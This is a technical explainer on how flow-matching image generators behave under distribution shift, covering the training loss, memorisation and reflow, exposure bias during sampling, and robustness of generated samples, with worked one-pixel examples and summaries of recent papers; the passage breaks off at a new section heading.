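# Flow-based image generators under distribution shift

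## What is a flow-based image generator, and what is a distribution shift for it?

A flow-based image generator is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by moving it along a learned velocity field. Given a partly formed image, the network predicts the direction and speed of the next small change, and a few dozen of these changes produce a finished image. Several well-known text-to-image systems work this way, and researchers also use flow-based models to sharpen photographs and reconstruct medical scans.

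A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An input that is very unlikely under the training distribution is called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Such inputs are a particular problem for image generators because sampling always produces an image, and a generator has no built-in way to reject a prompt that its training data never covered. It computes a velocity as it would for any other prompt and may well return a plausible image with no sign that anything is wrong, which is known as *silent extrapolation*. Most of the careful measurements come from small models and scientific imaging, and it is often unclear how far they hold for large commercial generators.

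### From noise to image

An image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, so one can think of it as a single point x in a space with that many dimensions. Generation moves this point according to a differential equation:

dx/dt = v(x, t, c)

Time t runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is the finished image. The velocity field v is the neural network. The condition c is whatever steers the result, such as a prompt, a class label or another image.

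To generate a picture, the software draws a starting point x₀ from a Gaussian distribution and solves the equation numerically. The simplest solver, Euler's method, holds the velocity fixed for a short time Δt, replaces x by x + Δt·v(x, t, c), and repeats until t reaches 1. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise with the same condition always gives the same picture.

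Large systems usually run the flow on codes instead of pixels. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller code and expands the code back into an image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large text-to-image and editing model whose autoencoder shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, so a 256 by 256 image becomes 16,384 numbers.

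### How training sets the velocity

In 2022 several groups developed nearly the same training method, now known as flow matching or, with straight paths, rectified flow. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a way to train an older family of models with less computation, while *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) presented it as a general way to carry one distribution to another along paths as straight as possible.

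The recipe is short. Draw a training image x₁ together with its condition c, draw a noise sample x₀, and draw a time t uniformly between 0 and 1. Mix the image and the noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

As t grows, xₜ travels in a straight line from the noise to the image at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₜ, t and c, and training adjusts it so that its output comes close to that velocity. The loss is the average squared error:

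L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

The network does not receive x₀ and x₁ themselves, and many different lines can pass through one and the same point. Under a squared error the best output at such a point is an average. Liu and colleagues give the exact minimiser, written here with the condition added:

v*(x, t, c) = E[ x₁ − x₀ | xₜ = x, c ]

The ideal velocity is the mean direction of all the lines that run through x at time t. Liu and colleagues prove that a sample which follows this averaged field has, at every time, the same distribution as the straight-line mixtures. Noise therefore ends up distributed like the training images, though samples need not follow any of the original lines. Two samples under the same condition cannot cross, because the equation would then have two solutions through one point. Training on single lines is enough to reach the averaged field, because the loss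 above has the same gradients as a loss against that field, as Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) show in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*. Nobody can compute the loss against the averaged field in practice for a large collection.

Suppose that each image is a single pixel and the training set contains only the values −1 and +1, in equal numbers. One training draw might be x₀ = 0.6, x₁ = −1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.2, and the target velocity is −1.6. Another draw might be x₀ = −0.067, x₁ = +1 and the same t. Its mixture is also 0.2, but its target is about +1.07. No network can match both targets, because its input is the same in both cases. The best output at that point is about −0.15, the mean of the two targets weighted by how probable each draw is.

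For this toy data set the ideal field has a formula. Let m be the expected final value given the present one, which works out as m = tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²). The velocity is then (m − x)/(1 − t). Starting from the noise value 0.6 and taking four Euler steps of 0.25 gives:

| t | x | Expected final value m | Velocity | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | −0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.197 | −0.337 | 0.366 |
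| 0.50 | 0.366 | 0.624 | +0.516 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.495 | 1.000 | +2.020 | 1.000 |

At t = 0 the noise carries no information about which image will follow, so the velocity points at the average of the training set. The sample therefore first drifts towards 0, a value that appears nowhere in that set. By the halfway mark the sample is at 0.366, which is much more likely to be on a line that ends at +1, so the velocity changes sign and the last step lands on +1. A sample that started at −0.6 would have followed the mirror-image path to −1. A real generator uses a network's estimate instead of the formula, but its early steps similarly settle the broad layout and its later steps fill in detail.

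### Diffusion models and normalising flows

Diffusion models are an earlier, closely related method. A process gradually adds noise to an image, and a network is trained to estimate the *score*, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images, which points towards more probable images. Reversing the noising process with the learned score generates new images.

With Gaussian noise, score and velocity carry the same information. Write s(x, t) for the score of the mixtures xₜ on the straight path. A short calculation from the definitions gives, for t above 0,

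v(x, t) = ( x + (1 − t)·s(x, t) ) / t

so anyone with a trained score can compute a velocity from it, and the reverse. Other noising schedules change the coefficients and leave the principle alone. In their 2022 paper Lipman and colleagues treat the paths of diffusion models as special cases of a wider family of Gaussian paths, and report that training a diffusion path by flow matching was more stable than the usual alternative.

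The two families look most different in how they sample. A diffusion sampler may add fresh noise at every step and use the score to correct for it, so the same starting point can lead to different images. It can also run deterministically, because the random process has a matching ordinary differential equation that produces the same distribution at each time. Both methods produce the same distribution of images if the score is perfect, but their results can differ in practice because every real score is imperfect. Evidence about diffusion models is therefore relevant to flows but not conclusive, because the two may differ in path, loss weighting and sampler.

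Normalising flows are also called flows, but their training is mostly different. A normalising flow is an invertible function T from noise to images, usually a stack of simple invertible blocks. Because T is invertible, the density of an image can be calculated from the density of the corresponding noise and how much T stretches space near it. If T doubles the volume of a small region, the density there halves. The formula is p(T(z)) = p₀(z) / |det J(z)|, where z is the noise, p₀ is its density and J is the matrix of derivatives of T. This gives an exact likelihood for any image, and engineers train the network to maximise the likelihood of the training images.

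The continuous normalising flow replaces the stack of blocks with a differential equation like the one above. This removes the determinant, as *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) notes. Training still takes a lot of computation, which *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) attributes to computing the divergence of the velocity field in high dimensions and tracking gradients along the whole numerical path at each training step. Emonet, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness in *Understanding Generalization In Conditional Flow Matching*: maximum likelihood does not determine the path, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. Flow matching prescribes the path in advance, as diffusion does, and keeps the deterministic equation of the continuous normalising flow. It needs no simulation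 during training. The likelihood can still be computed afterwards by integrating the divergence along the path, so it is a natural candidate for a warning signal on unfamiliar images.

### Generators whose makers call them flows

*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, reports that many top image systems have moved from classic diffusion to rectified flow and flow matching, partly for stability at scale and fewer sampling steps. *FLUX.2* (2025), from the developer Black Forest Labs, describes an image generator and editor built on "a latent flow matching architecture", in which a language model that also takes images as input passes its output to a rectified flow transformer. *Latent* means that the flow runs on an autoencoder's codes. The company's *FLUX 3*, which describes the next generation, attributes image, video, audio and robot-action capabilities to one "multimodal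 flow matching model".

*DiTailed* (2026), a paper on keeping objects consistent during image editing, lists Stable Diffusion 3 and the first Qwen-Image as rectified flow models, along with FLUX. A model's name is not a reliable sign of whether it is flow-based, because some models trained on straight paths still have "diffusion" in their names, and many of them use a transformer called the Multimodal Diffusion Transformer.

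### How researchers score the output

The most common score for a set of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A fixed recognition network extracts features from the generated images and from a reference set, and FID measures how far apart the means and covariances of the two sets of features are. A lower score is better. FID can mislead under a shift because the score depends on the reference set and on what the recognition network responds to.

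When a true image exists, researchers can compare the output with it directly. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, is 10·log₁₀(R²/MSE), where R is the range of pixel values and MSE is the mean squared pixel error. Higher is better. The Qwen-Image-2.0 autoencoder reproduces ImageNet photographs at 33.42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2% of the range. LPIPS compares the two images using the internal features of a recognition network, so a slight displacement affects it less than it affects a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Lower is better.

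AUROC measures how well a warning signal separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

*The Velocity Deficit* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of strong performance without a distribution shift. It multiplies a flow model's velocity by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and falls to 1 as the image forms. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, this improved FID from 13.68 to 7.58 with 50 network evaluations per image. The unmodified model reached only 8.65 with 250 evaluations. On MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, FID for text-to-image generation improved from 6.03 to 4.71. These comparisons are with the group's own baselines, so they don't show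 how the method ranks against others in the field.

Their explanation is that averaging over many lines makes the learned velocity too short all along the path. They say this hurts near the start, where the one-pixel sample above also headed for the middle of the data, and helps near the end, where it keeps leftover noise out of the image. This explanation is incomplete because, by the theorem of Liu and colleagues, even a velocity shortened by averaging produces the right distribution when a solver follows it exactly. Some of the gain must therefore come from correcting errors of the solver or the network, so even on familiar data a sampler does not quite follow the path that the theory describes.

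### Where a shift can enter

**Sampling itself** can give the network unfamiliar inputs, even when the prompt is ordinary and the training data covers the subject well. The network trains on states xₜ that are exact mixtures of a real image and noise. When it samples, every state after the first depends on its own earlier outputs, and each small error moves the next input a little further from those mixtures. *ReflexFlow* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias and finds that a flow's velocity error is markedly larger on the states it generates while sampling than on exact mixtures.

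A common case is an image drafted in only a few steps. FLUX.2 has a version that lets users choose the number of steps, and Black Forest Labs shows results at 6, 20 and 50 steps to illustrate the trade-off between speed and accurate lettering. Longer steps carry x further from the intended path before the next correction, which at least partly explains why a poster made in six steps may have garbled words. Strong guidance can have a similar effect. It extrapolates from the velocity without the prompt past the velocity with it, so the sampler follows a field that the regression loss never fitted directly. Users see the result as oversaturated colour.

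A shift is most visible in **the condition**. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* mentions the publication's own test for image generators, a horse-riding astronaut, chosen because it is unlikely to appear in training data. Horses, riders and astronauts are all common, but the combination is rare. The parts of a condition can also be unfamiliar. An image generator may struggle with a restaurant menu in Amharic, for example. According to the Qwen team, most systems learn mainly from English or Chinese lettering and have trouble with the characters, spacing and reading order of other scripts.

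The prompts that are unfamiliar to a generator change as its developers revise the training data. The Qwen team uses software to sort failed requests by probable cause. When the cause appears to be too few similar training examples, the software searches the data collection to check whether that category is scarce and assembles new examples for the next round of training, and people review the result. A prompt that was out-of-distribution for one version may therefore be ordinary for the next, and outside users have no direct way to tell.

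**The image or measurement to be restored** is a third place where shift can enter. Restoration starts from something incomplete, such as a blurred photograph or raw scanner readings, and uses the generator to supply what is missing. Suppose someone gives a phone app trained on recent digital portraits a scan of a scratched print from the 1920s. The scratches, film grain and clothes are all unlike the training data, and the app may return a smooth modern face that fits the surviving pixels but doesn't look like the person photographed. A restored portrait has to show that particular person, whereas many different images would satisfy a prompt for "an old woman by a window". Realistic structure that neither the data distribution nor the measurement supports is called a *hallucination*, and in a medical scan it can look like real anatomy.

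The network may receive the measurement as a condition, or the software may use it to correct x between steps. In the second case, an unusual measurement also produces unusual sampling states. Latent models can also lose detail in the autoencoder, because the flow cannot restore what the decoder cannot reproduce. In the Qwen team's comparison, the autoencoder of the video model Wan2.1 scored 31.29 decibels on ImageNet and 26.77 on text-rich images. Unfamiliarity with text-rich images may account for part of that gap, but small, dense lettering is also harder to compress.

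**The population that the outputs should represent** can differ from the training population even when every input to the network is familiar. A furniture shop in Hanoi might generate a thousand pictures of kitchens to plan a catalogue. Each picture could be convincing, with a prompt and sampling path well covered by training, but the set could still have the mix of kitchens found in another country. Nobody could detect this from a single picture because the error is in the proportions.

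Developers create some of this difference on purpose. From the 1024-pixel stage of training onwards, the Qwen team removes low-quality and heavily compressed images and selects for visual appeal, and its final training stages push the model further towards pictures that people prefer. This suits a customer who wants an attractive poster, but not a researcher who wants synthetic pictures to stand in for ordinary phone snapshots, because the filters are meant to remove pictures with bad light and cluttered backgrounds.

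## Why does training leave a flow's behaviour open away from its data?

Flow matching fits the network only to mixtures of training images and noise. Away from these mixtures, the network still outputs a velocity, but that velocity depends on the network's architecture and its tendency towards smooth functions. Haber, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Flow Matching* that training samples constrain the learned field only in the parts of space and time where they exist, and that a more expressive model does not remove the problem.

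### What the loss measures

Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, write the loss at a single time t as a weighted error:

Lₜ(v) = ∫ ‖v(x, t) − v*(x, t)‖² ρₜ(x) dx + constant

Here v* is the exact minimiser for the training set and ρₜ(x) is the density of noisy training images at time t. The training loss weights an error at x in proportion to this density. Where the density is zero, the network's output does not affect the loss. Ruthotto and Treister cut off their noise at a fixed distance, so their setting contains such places. Ordinary Gaussian noise gives every point a nonzero density, so v* has a definite value everywhere, but far from the data the density is too small to affect training in practice.

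For a generator that takes prompts, the weight is the joint density of the noisy image and the prompt. The noise spreads this density across images but not across prompts, so a prompt that never occurs in training has a weight of exactly zero for every x.

### Two training images and a distant point

The earlier one-pixel generator, with training values −1 and +1, is small enough to check by hand. Written as a single formula, its exact velocity is

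v = ( tanh( xt / (1 − t)² ) − x ) / (1 − t)

At t = 0.5, the noisy training samples form two overlapping clusters, centred on −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The velocity is about 0.52 at x = 0.5, the centre of one cluster, and about −4 at x = 3, five standard deviations from the centre of the nearer cluster. A point at x = 3 keeps that velocity for the rest of the path, so it arrives at 3 − 4 × 0.5 = +1, which is a training image.

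Training rarely samples points near x = 3. At t = 0.5, a mixture with the image +1 reaches x = 3 only if the noise value is 5, and a standard normal draw exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million tries. A second network could match the exact field everywhere, except that from t = 0.5 onwards it outputs 0 wherever x is above 2.5. Its expected loss at t = 0.5 would be higher by about 0.0002, on a total of about 1.8, and the difference would be even smaller at later times. Random variation between training batches would be much larger than these differences. Yet this network would leave the point at x = 3, far from both training images.

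Two of the penalties that Ruthotto and Treister study would produce roughly these two networks. The first penalises the size of the velocity, which pulls the fitted value towards 0 wherever the density is small compared with the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.001, the velocity at x = 3 shrinks from −4 to about −0.006, while the velocity at x = 0.5 hardly changes. The second penalises the second derivative, so the fit tends to continue in a straight line. The exact field is almost straight between x = 1.5 and x = 2, and extending that line to x = 3 gives about −4. The two fits are almost the same near the data but send a distant point to different places.

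Neural networks have tendencies of this kind even without an explicit penalty. A simple network of ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, so it continues in a straight line far enough out in any direction, whereas one made of tanh units levels off. The straight line happens to be right in this example, but the loss did not require it. Large image generators combine attention with normalisation layers, which makes it much harder to work out how they continue. A smooth continuation also has no visible break at the edge of the data, which is one reason warning signs can be missing.

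### Thin shells in high dimensions

The noisy samples cover most of the places a sampler is likely to visit when the data is a single pixel, but very little when it has thousands of dimensions. Lee, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?*, recall that Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to √(d − ½), with a variance of about ½. For an image code of 16,384 numbers, the length is about 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At t = 0.5, the noisy versions of one training image's code therefore lie about 64 units from that code multiplied by 0.5, in a shell less than one unit thick.

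Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, call these shells the supervision region. Their analysis uses scores but also covers flow matching. On ImageNet codes, they find almost no overlap between the shells of different images, except in roughly the first fifth of the path, where noise dominates. Inside a shell that doesn't overlap any other, the exact velocity points at the one training image in the centre.

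They then found that samples from SiT-XL, a pretrained ImageNet generator, left the shells within a few steps. They also compared four sizes of the same model. Larger models came closer to the exact field inside the shells, where the loss had weight, but departed further from it outside.

Lee and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulation that imitates this geometry. Noise that started in directions with sparse or missing data consistently led to failed samples, which they attributed to too little supervision of the velocity there. They then skipped such starting directions when sampling from image models they had already trained, and image quality improved. The networks were unchanged, so the gain must come from where the samples started. The gain doesn't show that the remaining samples represent the whole training distribution, because dropping starting points can also drop some kinds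 of image.

### The exact field only copies

A departure from the exact field is not necessarily a mistake. For a training set of n images x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾, the exact field has a closed form, which Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, use as their starting point:

v*(x, t) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, t) · (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x) / (1 − t)

The weight λᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖x − t·x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2(1 − t)²) ), and the weights add up to 1. With the two images −1 and +1, this gives the tanh formula above. As t approaches 1, the weight on the nearest training image approaches 1, and the velocity grows without limit at any point that is not a training image. Solving the equation exactly therefore produces only training images.

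A network that minimised the loss perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures. Every new picture a flow makes therefore depends on the network's learned field differing somewhere from the exact minimiser.

Bertrand and colleagues trained a network with a fixed 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. With 10 images, the network matched the exact field closely and failed to generalise. Above roughly 3,000 images, its samples moved clearly away from their nearest training images. The network's misses from the exact field were largest around t = 0.15 and near t = 1. A model trained on 1,000 images memorised them but had a low FID against the test set, so a good FID does not rule out copying.

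One experiment tested which of the two misses matters by using a hybrid that follows the exact field up to a time τ and the trained network afterwards. When τ was 0.2 or less, the samples were as novel as the network's own. When τ was 0.4 or more, they were almost identical to those from the exact field alone. So whether an image is new depends on what the network does early in the path.

*A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching* (2026) instead attributes memorisation to the surge in velocity at the end of the path, as t approaches 1. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) stops the flow just before t = 1 because the exact field may explode there. The surge would pull any sample onto a training image, but in the hybrid the choice of image was already made by t = 0.4. Switching to the network, which does not reproduce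 the surge, came too late to change that choice.

An earlier explanation for why these models produce new images instead of copying their training images was that the training targets are noisy, since each comes from a single random line. Bertrand and colleagues replaced the single lines with averages over up to 1,000 training images, and results improved slightly on CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces). So noise in the targets is probably not what prevents copying.

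The remaining factor is the network itself, and little is known about its effect. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that they have not characterised the velocity field a network learns, particularly away from the exact trajectories. Ruthotto and Treister replace the network with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and solve for the velocity directly. Without a penalty on second derivatives, their flows approach pure memorisation as the splines become finer. Adding the penalty lets the flows learn the underlying distribution about as well as a well-tuned density estimate, or better.

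These experiments are in one and two dimensions, and the theory behind them doesn't extend easily to images. It guarantees a stable solution when the penalty acts on derivatives whose order is more than half the number of dimensions, which is above 8,192 for a code of 16,384 numbers. Smoothness is therefore enough to explain generalisation in small problems, but as an explanation for large generators it is plausible and unproven.

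### Memorised pairs of noise and image

Rectified flow has an optional second stage, usually called reflow. A trained flow turns noise samples into images, and a new network trains on these fixed noise-image pairs to straighten the paths, so that sampling needs fewer steps. *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models* (Reu, Dromigny and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on fixed pairs can make the network reproduce those pairs even when they are arbitrary.

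The central test is two-dimensional. Each noise point is rotated by 180° and then shifted by 5 in both directions, so in each coordinate the noise value x₀ is paired with 5 − x₀. The lines between partners all cross at (2.5, 2.5) at t = 0.5. The average velocity there is 5 in each coordinate, which differs from the velocity of almost every pair. The trained flow still reproduced the rotation, although one might expect training to undo such a pairing.

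The reason is that the lines meet only at a single instant. At any other time, the position shows which noise value it came from, and the field

v = 5 − 2(x − 5t) / (1 − 2t)

fits every pair exactly. Take the noise values 1 and −1, whose partners are 4 and 6. At t = 0.49 the two samples are at 2.47 and 2.43, and they need velocities of 3 and 7. After a step of 0.02 they are at 2.53 and 2.57, each still on its own line. The solver has stepped over the crossing without evaluating the field there. The usual rule that samples cannot cross fails here, because the field has no finite value at the crossing. Training almost never draws t = 0.5 exactly, so the loss does not penalise the defect.

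Reu and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of pairs, sampled at finitely many times, some velocity field has zero loss. They don't prove that a network will find such a field, or that a solver will recover the pairs when it stops at other times, so the claim that this happens in practice rests on the experiments.

*Gradient variance*, which is how much the gradient of the loss changes from one random batch to the next, helps to explain why training settles on such fields. A field that fits every pair has a zero gradient on every batch, and so no variance. In one test, the group used pairs rotated by 30° and compared the field that performs this rotation with the optimal transport field, which moves the noise the least total squared distance. Without added noise, the rotating field had the lower variance. Low variance therefore indicates that a field matches its pairs, even if the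 pairs are poor. When the group measured the optimal transport field on pairs rotated by 180°, the variance was lowest where the lines cross, so high variance does not mark crossings either.

Adding a little random noise to the mixtures during training means that several pairs can produce the same point at the same time, so the network has to average over them again. In the 30° test, enough noise gave the optimal transport field the lower variance.

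The group repeated the comparison on CelebA, starting from benchmark pairs in which the optimal partners are known. They shuffled the partners at random in one experiment and imitated reflow in the other by training on the outputs of an earlier flow. The table gives the average distance from each generated image to its training partner and to its optimal partner, with and without added noise of size 0.05.

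| Training pairs | Number | Added noise | Distance to training partner | Distance to optimal partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 5,000 | No | 28.57 | 50.40 |
| Shuffled | 5,000 | Yes | 55.02 | 34.25 |
| Shuffled | 50,000 | No | 45.98 | 46.78 |
| Shuffled | 50,000 | Yes | 56.48 | 30.05 |
| Imitated reflow | 5,000 | No | 8.63 | 43.35 |
| Imitated reflow | 5,000 | Yes | 25.08 | 31.35 |
| Imitated reflow | 50,000 | No | 12.76 | 38.16 |
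| Imitated reflow | 50,000 | Yes | 16.29 | 32.54 |

With 5,000 shuffled pairs and no noise, the network clearly learned the random partners. With 50,000, its outputs were about as far from the random partners as from the optimal ones, which Reu and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. In the imitated reflow with 50,000 pairs, noise changed the distance to the training partner by less than that distance varied between images. The evidence that networks memorise pairs is therefore strongest for small sets, but developers who use reflow can generate as many pairs as their computing budget allows.

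Ordinary flow matching avoids this failure because it draws fresh noise each time it uses an image, so there is no fixed pairing to learn. This is compatible with Bertrand and colleagues' finding that noisy targets do not explain novelty. They made the targets less random but still drew fresh noise for the inputs, and they looked for copied images, whereas Reu and colleagues looked for copied pairings.

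Reflow can make a model harder to link to its original training data while the model memorises a fixed set of noise–output pairs more closely. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) studies how easily an outsider could tell whether a recording was in a music generator's training set. In a preliminary test, one round of reflow substantially reduced the gap between training recordings and unseen ones. For noise that lies between the memorised pairs, the loss again doesn't determine the output, which depends on the network.

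## What happens when sampling reaches states the network was not trained on?

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the exact mixtures a flow trains on and the states it reaches while sampling. It can arise even with an ordinary prompt, and it does more harm if later steps enlarge the earlier errors of the network and the solver than if they cancel them.

### Errors that feed back

Huang and colleagues define the exposure bias at time t as v(x̂ₜ, t) − v(xₜ, t), where xₜ is an exact mixture and x̂ₜ is the state that the sampler reaches instead. Let e be the gap between these two states, r the network's error on the exact mixture and δ the exposure bias. One Euler step of length h then gives

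e(next) = e + h·r + h·δ

The final gap is therefore at most the total of r along the path plus the total of δ. Ordinary flow matching reduces only r, because its loss never evaluates the network at x̂ₜ.

Some of the gap that Huang and colleagues measured between sampled states and exact mixtures would appear even with a perfect network. The mixture xₜ lies on the straight line between one noise sample and one training image, and a correct flow does not follow that line. In the one-pixel example, if the noise value 0.6 is paired with the image −1, the line is at 0.2 when t = 0.25, but an Euler step along the exact velocity field leads to 0.45. The exposure bias is then about −0.19, although the field contains no error. A perfect flow with a perfect solver would have the same distribution of states as the mixtures, so none of its inputs would be unfamiliar. Its error on sampled states would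 still look large, because those states carry less information about which training image the noise was paired with.

Huang and colleagues also compared frequencies. An image's low frequencies are its broad areas of light and colour, and its high frequencies are edges and grain. On 5,000 ImageNet samples, the network's velocity had too little low-frequency content early in sampling and too little high-frequency content later. The exposure bias was mostly low-frequency in the early steps. They conclude that missing layout information starts the drift.

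The frequency shortfall is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned its task badly, because averaging alone would produce a similar pattern. At the start, the network's input is almost pure noise, so it can reproduce the noise part of the target but has to replace the particular image with an average. That mostly removes low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy. Near the end, the image is nearly complete, and the network can't fully recover the fine grain of the remaining noise.

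Their remedy, ReflexFlow, changes the training. At each iteration the software takes one sampling step with the network's own velocity, from an exact mixture to a slightly wrong state x̂. It then applies two corrections:

- *Anti-drift rectification* trains the velocity at x̂ to point towards the training image.
- *Frequency compensation* gives the ordinary loss more weight at the positions where the exposure bias is large.

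The rectification term compares only directions. Training a network to output the remaining displacement, x₁ − x̂, as its velocity raised FID on CIFAR-10 from 12.55 to 317. The displacement shrinks as the sample approaches the image, so a sampler that follows it from t = 0 to t = 1 stops with about 37% of the distance left.

The table gives FID after 50 sampling steps, for models of 131 million parameters.

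| Data | Standard flow | Rectification only | Compensation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 pixels, no guidance | 56.69 | 54.89 | 52.30 | 51.58 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels, with guidance | 28.22 | 26.36 | 25.39 | 25.07 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | 12.55 | 11.54 | 11.46 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels | 17.41 | 15.92 | 15.99 | 14.82 |
| CelebA, 64 pixels | 7.04 | 6.83 | 4.96 | 4.53 |

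The largest gain, 36% on CelebA, comes mostly from frequency compensation. That term still computes its loss on exact mixtures, so most of the gain does not come from training the network on its own drifted states. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of iterations, although ReflexFlow uses more computation because it runs the network three times per iteration instead of once. In a longer run with a 675-million-parameter model, FID fell from 18.83 to 15.45 without guidance but only from 4.36 to 4.16 with it. Since people normally use image generators with guidance, the smaller gain is probably more relevant.

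Huang and colleagues write that extra sampling steps often amplify exposure bias and that the standard model degrades as steps increase. Their own results are mixed. The standard model's FID on ImageNet improved from 58.57 with 30 steps to 54.96 with 500, but its Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, fell from 24.70 to 24.24. Smaller steps reduce the solver's error, and on FID this evidently outweighed any increase in exposure bias. ReflexFlow reached an FID of 52.37 with only 30 steps, so a finer solver could not have produced its advantage.

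### Errors along the data and errors off it

FID does not show how errors change an individual sample. An error can turn one plausible picture into another, or into something that resembles no real picture. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold*, study when only the first outcome occurs. They call this *robustness of the support*, meaning that the generated samples shift along the region that the data occupies but do not leave it.

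They model learning errors by adding a small vector ε·χ(x, t) to every step of the sampler, in any direction. To first order in ε, the density of finished samples then changes by

change at x = −ε · p(x) · Σᵢ ( div χᵢ + χᵢ·sᵢ )

The sum runs over the steps, sᵢ is the score at step i, and each term is evaluated at the point the path to x had reached at that step. The change has p(x), the original density at x, as a factor, so it is zero wherever p(x) is zero. This holds for both flows and diffusion models.

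This result applies only in the limit of tiny errors, and its derivation leaves out the edge of the support. Suppose a flow spreads its samples evenly between 0 and 1, and an error moves them all up by 0.1. A tenth of them now lie outside the original range. In the limit of tiny shifts, the distribution changes only at the two endpoints, which still count as part of the support. The formula therefore can't explain why images would survive a sizeable error, since that requires something to push displaced samples back.

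The one-pixel flow has such a force. Near the end of the path, the nearest training image x₁ dominates and the velocity is (x₁ − x)/(1 − t), so the pull at a given distance grows as t approaches 1. If every velocity is wrong by 0.5 and the solver takes steps of 0.02, the sample finishes only 0.01 from the training image, because the last step cancels all the earlier displacement and leaves only its own error of 0.5 × 0.02.

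With more dimensions, the pull must act across the data, not along it, or every sample would end at the same picture. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq describe this using *Lyapunov vectors*, the directions in which a small disturbance has grown most (or shrunk least) by the end of sampling. For d-dimensional data, a model is *aligned* if its top d Lyapunov vectors are perpendicular to the score at the boundary of the data. The score there points towards the data, so directions perpendicular to it run along the data. In an aligned model, errors therefore survive mainly in directions that lead to other plausible samples.

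Their theorem gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for alignment in an exact model that compresses space overall. They are that, in the last part of the path, the flow stretches space somewhat along the data, the velocity is close to linear in those directions, and movement along the data and movement across it hardly affect each other. In effect, the field ends as an even pull towards the data. However, a definition just before the theorem caps each stretching factor at 1, while the stretching condition needs factors above 1. It is safer to treat the theorem as a description of a mechanism than as a guarantee for a particular network.

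The first experiment used the *two moons*, points scattered along two crescents in the plane. When large errors were added to a diffusion model's score, the samples moved along the crescents and hardly left them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, moving a generated digit along its most sensitive direction gave another recognisable digit, while moving it along the hundredth most sensitive produced artefacts. On CIFAR-10, the score of a pretrained score-based model was perturbed at every step. Even with errors of size 1, the pictures looked no different and had similar likelihoods, about 3.7 bits per dimension. This test is milder than it sounds because an error of 1 is small in the final steps. When the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a typical component of the score is about 100.

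Chandramoorthy and de Clercq trained three kinds of flow-matching models on the two moons and added errors of 0.5 and 1 to the velocity. Samples stayed closest to the crescents with optimal-transport flow matching, which pairs noise with nearby data before training, and with stochastic interpolants, which also allow curved paths between noise and data. Plain flow matching did not show the same robustness. All three appeared less robust than the diffusion model, even when the diffusion model sampled deterministically, so fresh noise during sampling does not explain the difference. Some flow paths enlarged small disturbances, which they never observed in the diffusion models.

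Optimal-transport flow matching was also the best aligned of the three, as the theory suggests. The stochastic interpolant was less aligned but still looked fairly robust, so alignment doesn't fully explain the ranking.

The comparison between flows and diffusion is uneven. The two researchers calculated the diffusion scores for the two moons numerically, while the flows were trained networks that already had errors of their own. The researchers also judged the perturbed samples mostly by eye. The added errors are not equivalent either, because converting a score error of 0.5 to velocity on a straight path gives an error of 0.5·(1 − t)/t, which shrinks to zero as the image nears completion. A velocity error of 0.5 stays the same size to the end, when little time is left to correct it. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests used only diffusion models. The result is a reason to test large flows for this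 weakness, but it is not evidence that they have it.

### A steep velocity near the finished image

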